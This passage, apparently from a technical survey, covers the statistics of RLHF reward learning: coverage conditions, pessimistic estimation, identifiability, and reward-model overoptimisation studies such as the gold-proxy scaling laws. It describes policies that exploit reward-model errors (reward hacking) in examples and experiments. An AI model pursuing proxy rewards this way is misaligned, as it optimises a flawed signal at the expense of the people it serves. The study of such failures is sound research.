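| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The features of $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the summary, so labels on that pair determine $\theta_2$ but give no information about $\theta_1$. The only evidence about $\theta_1$ is the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the invented citation wins this comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$.

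When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta_1$ grows, because no label points the other way. The estimate stops at 1.36 only because the setup limits the length of $\theta$ to 2; with a limit of 10, it would stop at about 7. A learner that maximises the fitted reward then picks $a_1$ and has a regret of 1.0. If $a_3$ wins instead, the learner picks $a_4$, provided the other pair has enough labels to show that $\theta_2$ is positive.

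Zhu and colleagues bound the expected regret by multiplying the probability of the unlucky label (above 0.26), the probability of an event on the other pair (0.5), and a regret of at least 1. The product, 0.13, exceeds the 0.1 in their theorem. They justify the factor of 0.5 only for $n>500$, although the theorem covers every $n$ above 1.

The theorem holds for small $n$ too, because the event on the other pair is unnecessary. Whenever the estimate of $\theta_1$ is positive, $a_1$ scores higher than $a_4$ and $a_2$ scores higher than $a_3$, whatever the estimate of $\theta_2$. The unlucky label makes this estimate positive except when $a_1$ wins nearly all of its comparisons, because the limit on the length of $\theta$ can then push the estimate below zero. This exception has probability at most about 2% for any $n$. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.26 at every sample size and approaches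 0.27 as $n$ grows.

### Why the reward estimate still converges

In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true parameters. The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. For a vector $u$ and a matrix $M$, write $\|u\|_M=\sqrt{u^\top M u}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

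Here $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance of feature differences from the first section, $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the limit on the length of $\theta$, and $C$ is a constant. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps the setup allows. It is small when gaps can be large, because people then choose the same way almost every time and each label carries little information. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

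With $\lambda=0$, the square of the left side is the average squared error in the reward gap over the pairs that people compared. It is a training error, like $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ in the previous section, but for gaps. In the example, leaving out the unused third feature,

$$\Sigma_D=\begin{pmatrix}1/n & 0\\ 0 & (n-1)/n\end{pmatrix}$$

After the unlucky label, the estimate of $\theta_1$ is wrong by 2.36. The matrix gives the square of this error a weight of $1/n$, so it contributes $2.36/\sqrt n$ to the measured error, or 0.24 with 100 comparisons and 0.024 with 10,000. The error in $\theta_1$ itself does not change. The estimate converges only in the directions that the comparisons measure, but the learner's choice depends on $\theta_1$.

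### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Pessimism takes account of how little the data reveal about $\theta_1$. The pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimator of Zhu and colleagues has four steps.

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all parameters $\theta$ with $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le f$, where $f$ is the right side of the bound above. The set contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$.
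3. For each policy, find its lowest expected reward over the set, measured relative to a reference vector $v$. Apart from the limit on the length of $\theta$, this equals
$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\big)-f\,\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\big)\big\|_2$$
4. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

The norm in step 3 is the measure of feature coverage from the first section, so the formula subtracts more from a policy that differs from $v$ in directions that people rarely compared.

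The example uses $v=0$, as the proof does, and this is also the feature vector of $a_3$. The theory doesn't specify the constant in $f$, but $f=5/\sqrt n$ is large enough here for the set to contain the true parameters in more than 95% of large datasets. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 5 for $a_1$ and $a_2$, 0 for $a_3$ and 0.05 for $a_4$. After the unlucky label, the pessimistic rewards are −3.54 for $a_1$, −3.64 for $a_2$, 0 for $a_3$ and 0.05 for $a_4$, so the learner picks $a_4$, the best response.

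With only 100 comparisons, the margin on $a_4$ would be 0.5. The learner would then usually pick $a_3$, with a regret of 0.1. It needs about 2,500 comparisons before a summary's estimated value of 0.1 exceeds the margin.

The general guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\big\|_2$$

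The coverage condition requires the last factor to stay bounded as $n$ grows. This is single-policy coverage because it concerns only the best policy. In the example, the factor is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which approaches 1. (The paper prints it without the square root, which makes no difference in the limit.) The factor is small even though $a_4$ never appears in the data and so has an infinite density ratio, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ in the same way that $a_1$ differs from $a_2$.

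No method can do much better in general. For a coverage factor of up to $\Lambda$ and a large enough $n$, Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which any learner has a regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach beyond linear rewards. Their method also fits the reward by maximum likelihood and plans for the worst case over a confidence set. It can learn any policy that the data cover, and they prove lower bounds showing that some such coverage is necessary. (Confidence sets are hard to compute for large networks, so language models need a different form of pessimism, which a later section describes.)

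### The choice of reference point

Whether pessimism succeeds in this example depends on the choice of $v$. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. Here that vector belongs to $a_2$, which appears in every comparison. Relative to $a_2$, the data cover $a_1$ well, and both responses without an invented citation lie in the poorly covered direction.

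With $v=\phi(a_2)$ and 10,000 comparisons, the pessimistic reward is $0.10-0.05=0.05$ for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. For $a_4$, it is −3.44 if the single label is lucky and −6.26 if it is unlucky. The learner therefore almost always picks an answer with an invented citation and has a regret of at least 1.0, compared with an expected regret of 0.27 for plain maximum likelihood.

This is consistent with the guarantee, because with the new reference vector the coverage factor is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the improvement from more labels. The data contain only one label about invented citations, so the reference vector in effect determines whether the learner uses them. A developer who already knows that an answer without invented citations is a safe default can encode that in $v$, but following the rule of thumb makes the learner cautious relative to the wrong default.

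A few more comparisons would settle the matter more reliably. For learners that can request labels, Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. Here, that pair would be an answer with an invented citation and one without.

### Why the data must cover differences

The poor coverage of $\theta_1$ comes from the form of the feedback. If people had given $a_1$ and $a_2$ numerical scores on a scale where an answer with neither feature gets 0, the average scores would approach −0.9 and −1.0. A learner could estimate the penalty for an invented citation from the score of $a_2$, and the value of a summary from the difference between the two scores. It could then identify $a_4$ as the best response without anyone having scored it.

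Comparing the same two responses discards the first piece of information, because both contain the invented citation and it cancels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for multi-step decisions in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. Covering the features is sufficient when the data include rewards, but when the data contain only preferences, the differences between the compared sequences must also cover the feature space, because the reward has to be estimated from those differences.

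### Groups that nobody compared

In the example, one label connects answers that contain an invented citation with answers that don't. Sometimes there is no such label, as with the two disconnected pairs in the first section. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) describes the same gap for a judge who never compares items 1, 2 and 3 with items 4, 5 and 6. If each item has its own free score, adding any constant to the scores of items 1, 2 and 3 doesn't change the likelihood.

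Shared features can remove this ambiguity. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an exact condition for linear rewards. Suppose the comparisons divide the responses into $K$ connected groups and the reward has $p$ free parameters. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features for each response, and let $G$ be the matrix with one column for each group, containing 1 for its members and 0 for the rest. The choice probabilities on the compared pairs determine all the parameters if and only if

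$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G,\ \Phi\,]=K+p$$

In other words, no weighted combination of features may be constant within every group. If one were, its weight would cancel from every comparison.

One of their examples has four alternatives, with features $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in one group and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ in the other. The South African answers from the first section fit this example. Their features were naming the right president and advising the user to check recent sources, and the comparisons determined only the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2=1.39$. Suppose other people compare a bare "Ramaphosa" with an answer that names Zuma and advises checking, and 60% prefer the first. That gives $\theta_1-\theta_2=\log(60/40)\approx0.41$.

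Solving the two equations gives 0.90 for the correct name and 0.49 for the advice. These values rank all four answers, although nobody compared answers across the two groups. The rank in the condition is 4, as required for two groups and two parameters.

The solution depends on both features having the same value in both groups. It would also fail if the second group were in French and the first in English. Language would then be constant within each group, so a model with a feature for language would fail the rank condition. Without that feature the model would meet the condition, but only by assuming that people do not care about the language.

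Meeting the rank condition also does not guarantee a usable estimate from finite data. Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem meets the condition, so unlimited labels on both compared pairs would determine $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and therefore the reward of the isolated response $a_4$. But with one label on the second pair, the estimate of $\theta_1$ goes to the edge of the allowed range, which statisticians call separation. Li and Xu note that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the limit or penalty the analyst imposes.

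Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DIAL* when they fitted a free score for each of 20 chatbots to human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. They split the data repeatedly, and the fit was finite in every split only with 800 or more comparisons. Their alternative first learns a common pattern of scores from 21 language-model judges. The human comparisons are then needed only to estimate how strongly people's preferences follow that pattern, so they don't have to connect all the chatbots. With all the judges' data, this method's rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings even when it used few human comparisons.

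The shared pattern adds error if people's preferences depart from it. For large samples, Cai, Fan and colleagues show that the expected excess log loss is about $19/(2n)$ for 20 free scores and $1/(2n)+\Delta$ for a single shared direction, where $\Delta$ is the loss from the pattern's mismatch with people's preferences. If $\Delta$ is 0.01, the shared direction does better up to about 900 comparisons. After that, the free scores do better, because more comparisons reduce their error but not $\Delta$.

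### What carries over to real datasets

Preference data for language models are almost always disconnected. A dataset with two new responses for each prompt has as many groups as prompts, and any further response to one of those prompts is as isolated as $a_4$. The reward model can score such a response only through features that the response shares with others. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) accordingly defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph and, for models with features, to the features as well.

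Leaderboards are different because the same models appear in many comparisons. According to *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), if each pair of $N$ items has the same chance of being compared, that chance should be at least of order $\log N/N$ to keep the comparison graph connected. For 100 models, $\log N/N$ is about 4.6%, or roughly 230 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

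Zhu and colleagues' proof that maximum likelihood fails at every sample size $n$ uses a different sampling distribution for each $n$, although they state the theorem for a single one. In the proof, the informative pair makes up a share $1/n$ of the data, so the number of informative comparisons stays at one. If that pair made up a fixed 1% of the data, 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 informative ones. The chance that most of the informative labels favour the invented citation is 27% with one label, 12% with five, 5% with eleven and below one in 100,000 with 101. For a fixed source of data that includes the informative pair, more labels therefore solve the problem, although slowly if the pair is rare.

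The example better models two other situations. One is missing support, such as when developers collect another 100,000 comparisons between answers that all contain invented citations. The other is a reward that depends on many rare features. With ten independent undesirable features, each with a true value of −1 and a single informative comparison, there is a 96% chance that at least one label favours the undesirable answer. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will then adopt that feature if it can. The number of comparisons that separate good answers from the bad ones the policy could switch to is a better guide to this risk than total dataset size.

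The learner in the example also maximises the fitted reward without a KL penalty, whereas RLHF usually has one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner with this penalty can use the plain maximum-likelihood estimate, without pessimism, if the data cover the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal under the penalised objective gives each response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover these policies to some degree.

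The protection weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires is proportional to a coverage coefficient times $\frac{6}{\beta}e^{2/\beta+1}$. The second factor is about 1,800 for $\beta=0.5$ and about $8\times10^{10}$ for $\beta=0.1$. The coverage coefficient is 1 if both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. Regret in this result also includes the penalty, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still have a lower true reward than the best response.

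All the guarantees from Zhu and colleagues described so far assume a linear reward with fixed features. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for nonlinear reward models, but it contains a term that does not shrink as labels accumulate, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

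## Summarisation and chat models trained against a fixed reward model

Language models trained with RLHF fail more gradually than the learner in the four-response problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

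Mapping this pattern in detail would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a large reward model. The GPT-3 models they used are long out of date, but later studies still use their design.

### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters and came from the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. For each prompt, a policy wrote two responses, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out another 10,000. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which counts as true quality in this setup.

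They optimised with best-of-$N$ sampling and with reinforcement learning using PPO. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, which is 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N=60{,}000$. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score closely followed

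$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, but it cannot hold close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

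Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score held up better as optimisation continued. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any KL divergence. It only made training stop earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

One riddle in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts do not follow the average curve, though, and out of 30,000 answers the proxy picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

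### The effect of more comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, so repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which took as many training steps as the four passes, gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

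Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a scaling law for the number of comparisons $n$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $n$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ reached with each proxy. This peak was roughly linear in $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the smallest proxy the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, although a plain $\log n$ did almost as well at 0.990. On the $\sqrt{\log n}$ curve, increasing $n$ from 600 to 30,000 gives two thirds of the gain in peak score that comes from increasing it to 300,000.

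A simple model explains the slow growth. Give every possible response an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with KL divergence at most $K$ from the reference gains at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}$$

The $n$ comparisons contain at most $2n$ responses, of which about $2pn$ are relevant. The best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Any response outside the data has an average expected reward whatever the labels are, so choosing it gains nothing. (Real reward models generalise between responses, which this model rules out.)

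In this model, true reward reaches a plateau and does not decline. If the learner scores each response by its expected reward given the labels, the policy's learned reward equals its true reward on average, and allowing a larger KL divergence cannot reduce either. A shortage of labels therefore cannot by itself explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model must also score some poorly covered responses too high instead of falling back to the average.

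### Which part of the curve comes from distribution shift

Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a response whose proxy score is 3 above average has an expected gold score only 2 above average. Stronger selection on the proxy still raises the expected gold score, but by a third less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this effect, which requires no distribution shift other than the one selection causes.

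Noise of this kind cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore most of the $b$ term, to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where its scores follow the gold scores less closely. This is an interpretation, since no experiment varied the shift alone. They also note that noise with a different distribution could bend the curve.

An example shows how rare, large errors do this. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on one type of response. This type makes up 1% of samples and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 5.

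| $N$ | Average score of the chosen response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | about 0 |

The misjudged type goes from 1% of responses to nearly all of them. Its score could be wrong because it had too few labels, because those labels were noisy, or because the reward model was too small to tell it apart from good responses. Distribution shift makes the error common whichever of these caused it, so they are not competing explanations.

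Label noise cannot explain the downturn in the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the peak still grew with $\sqrt{\log n}$, though the fit was looser. Limited capacity probably contributes, since every proxy in the 2022 study was smaller than the gold model and $b$ fell as proxies grew. Learned shortcuts are another possible cause (see the section on robot tasks).

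The shift in best-of-$N$ is also a case of thin support, because every response it returns was sampled from the reference policy. If no scores tie, its coverage coefficient is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. At $N=1{,}000$ the coefficient is about 500, so under the earlier bound the average error can be up to 22 times the training error.

### What a synthetic judge can show

Because the gold model defines the truth, any gap between gold and proxy scores must come from learning and optimisation. With human labels, the gap could also come from people choosing answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out this second source of error.

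The gold model also learned from human comparisons, and the optimised responses it scores may lie outside its training data, where its mistakes are still treated as correct scores. It and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may also share errors, which would make the proxies look better than they are. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises the same concern about its own experiments, where the gold model and proxies all came from the Qwen3 family. People also saw the rise and fall in the summaries of 2020, so it does not depend on a synthetic judge. How far a given policy can safely move from its reference is less certain to carry over to human judgement.

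### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

If the decline comes from a reward model fitted to old responses, developers could refit it to the new ones. They could pay for fresh labels, which a later section covers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead reweights the old labels.

The starting point is the misspecified reward model from the first section, whose best fit depends on which responses it is trained on. Suppose a summary can contain few, some or many details, and some is best. The reward model can only add or subtract the same fixed amount for each step up in detail.

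| Details | True reward | Share under the reference policy | Share under the current policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 | 60% | 5% | 1/12 |
| Some | 1 | 35% | 35% | 1 |
| Many | 0 | 5% | 60% | 12 |

With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, the best-fitting reward model adds 0.54 for each step from few details to some to many, because most informative pairs compare few details with some. Training against this reward model pushes the policy towards many details. On pairs from the current policy, the best fit subtracts 0.54 per step. Statisticians call the first estimate inconsistent for the current policy, because no number of labels on the reference policy's pairs would bring it to the best fit for the current policy's pairs.

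Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each old pair by how much more often the current policy $\pi$ would produce that pair:

$$w(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

In the example, a comparison of "some" with "many" gets a weight of 12, and a comparison of "few" with "some" gets 1/12. The weighted old data have the same expected loss as data from the current policy, and the fit becomes −0.54 per step without any new summaries or labels. The old labels remain valid because people's choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy produced them. The prompt distribution cancels out of the formula, so these weights correct a shift in responses but not in prompts.

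The researchers prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels and shrinks as $n$ grows. The excess loss goes to zero with more comparisons as long as $W$ is finite. This guarantee covers only the reward model, and the trained policy may still not reach the optimum.

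### Where weighting fails

A weight can only change how much an existing comparison counts. If a response is too rare under the reference policy to appear in the data, weighting cannot make up for its absence, even if the current policy produces it often.

Responses that do appear can get extreme weights. If a policy makes each token of a 50-token response 10% more probable, the response's density ratio is $1.1^{50}\approx117$, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 13,800. A few pairs then dominate the loss. The effective sample size, a common measure of this problem, is the number of unweighted records that would give similar precision. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that it depends on the chi-squared divergence. For $n$ pairs of responses to one prompt, it is $n$ divided by the square of the coverage coefficient. In the summary example the coefficient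 is 7.6, so 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 175.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimates generally need about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples. A policy with a KL divergence of 10, such as best-of-60,000 sampling, has a divergence of 20 over pairs of responses. Importance weighting would then need about $e^{20}$ comparisons, or nearly 500 million.

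Even good importance weights may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when a network can classify all its training data correctly, the effect of the weights fades over repeated passes. Reward models trained for a single pass should be less affected, because the weights did matter early in training.

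### The algorithm and its results

The full method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), alternates between the two models:

1. Sample pairs from the reference policy, label them and fit a reward model without weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model, using 100,000 sampled responses in most experiments.
3. Compute a weight for every original pair from the current policy, and refit the reward model with these weights.
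4. Reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts future reward. Then train the policy further, with a KL penalty that now measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous round.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In principle, the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, but that would take too much computation. In one setup, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

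The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO raised the true reward and then lowered it. Three rounds with raw importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum.

The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and a chatbot dataset limited to short exchanges. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs and evaluated the final policies. The table gives the share of final responses that the gold model rated above the dataset's reference responses.

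| Task and model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
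| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

For Pythia 6.9B, the researchers used GRPO, a relative of PPO. Only the Pythia 1B summarisation results are averages over several runs. The gains over PPO are large for summarisation but only three or four points for chat. They also held when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three rounds.

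It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. To control the noise, the researchers capped the largest ratios and then raised the weights to the power 0.001. The resulting weights never exceed 1.005, and even a pair that is $e^{100}$ times less probable under the current policy still has a weight of about 0.90. The refitted reward model was therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original.

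A separate test suggests that most of the gain comes from the KL penalty instead. In single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries, PPO reached 59.6%, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the penalty's reference point reached 67.5%, which is 7.9 points of the 9.0-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are too small a difference to distinguish from chance, since changing the flattening exponent in similar runs moved the result between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. Three rounds reached 71.7%, so repeated refitting may help.

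Moving the penalty's reference point helped, even though it lets the policy move further from the original data, which should make overoptimisation worse if the old reward model fails there. This suggests that the standard penalty had stopped PPO before the reward model became useless. Weakening the ordinary penalty also improved PPO, though not as much as the full method did. The argument for weighting is sound, and the toy problem supports it, but the language model results are better evidence for moving the reference point than for weighting.

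### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well accuracy on these comparisons carries over to other datasets. They studied weak-to-strong learning, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

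The experiments used three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). In each, a small model learned from half of the original training labels, then labelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the larger Llama model agreed with the original labels on the helpfulness test sets.

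| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |

The HelpSteer3 model is 75.7% accurate on held-out HelpSteer3 data but little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who tested it only on the held-out data would miss this drop.

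Held-out accuracy can also select the wrong model. A training variant that encourages confident predictions scored 71.9% on HelpSteer3, 3.8 points below the standard method. But it beat the standard method on the other two datasets, scoring 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful and 71.5% on UltraFeedback.

Better labels would remove only a small part of the loss. Across all 24 combinations of model family, training set and different test set, the standard method scored on average 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the test set's own domain. Training the strong model on the original labels of its training set still left a gap of 5.22 points, so weak labels accounted for only 1.15. Le and colleagues reduced that 1.15 to 0.23 with a penalty that keeps the model's representations close to those of the pretrained model.

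The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the rules for choosing between responses also differ. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as helpful, which better coverage of responses would not fix. A shift does not always reduce accuracy. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels reached 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

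Accuracy on a fixed test set can still be informative when optimisation stays close to the reference policy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict results in best-of-$N$ sampling. In RLHF, results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered reward models' inputs and found that the resulting loss of accuracy did not correlate significantly with the quality of the trained policies (−0.26, $p=0.47$). Those figures correspond to only about ten reward models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

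Where an answer key exists, one can test the reward model more directly, on the responses the policy writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* did this for all 25,600 answers in each run of the experiment described in the first section. The reward scored a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time.

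## Direct preference optimisation with a stronger penalty for leaving the data

When training on a fixed set of comparisons makes a model worse, the comparisons may lack the information needed to do better, or the training method may use them badly. Huang and colleagues ask which of these explains overoptimisation. A different loss on the same data might be enough if the method is at fault, but only new comparisons will help if information is missing.

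In the problem with invented citations, a pessimistic learner found the best response from the same data on which maximum likelihood failed, so the failure there came from the method rather than the data. But searching a confidence set, as that learner did, is impractical for a large language model. Language-model training relies instead on a KL penalty, which DPO builds into its loss.

### Why a small KL divergence does not ensure coverage

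Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a response whose reference probability is one in a million, and scales all other responses down equally. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 1.15-0.09=1.06$$

and its coverage coefficient is

$$0.1\times\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\times\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 10{,}001$$

The coverage coefficient averages the density ratio, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, which is only 11.5 for a ratio of 100,000. Best-of-7 sampling has almost the same KL divergence, 1.09, but a coefficient of only 3.8. The coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a small coefficient implies a small KL divergence, but the coefficient can be arbitrarily large for a given KL divergence.

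Suppose the reward model scores the rare response 1 too high and everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution is only 0.001, but its average error under this policy is 0.1. With $\beta=0.05$, a common setting for DPO, the KL penalty for leaving the data is 0.053, which is less than the 0.1 the policy gains from the error.

Training would also continue past 10%. If all the other responses have equal scores and the mistake puts the rare response's score 1 above theirs, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the rare response 99.8% of the time. An advantage of 0.58 is enough to reach 10%.

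### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the coverage coefficient itself. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(C^\pi-1)$$

The last term is half the chi-squared divergence, multiplied by $\beta$. Write $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the density ratio. At the optimum, a small change in any response's probability must leave the objective unchanged, apart from a term that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Differentiating gives

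$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+g(x)$$

where $g(x)$ depends only on the prompt. DPO has $\beta\log z$ in place of the first term. As in DPO, $g(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves

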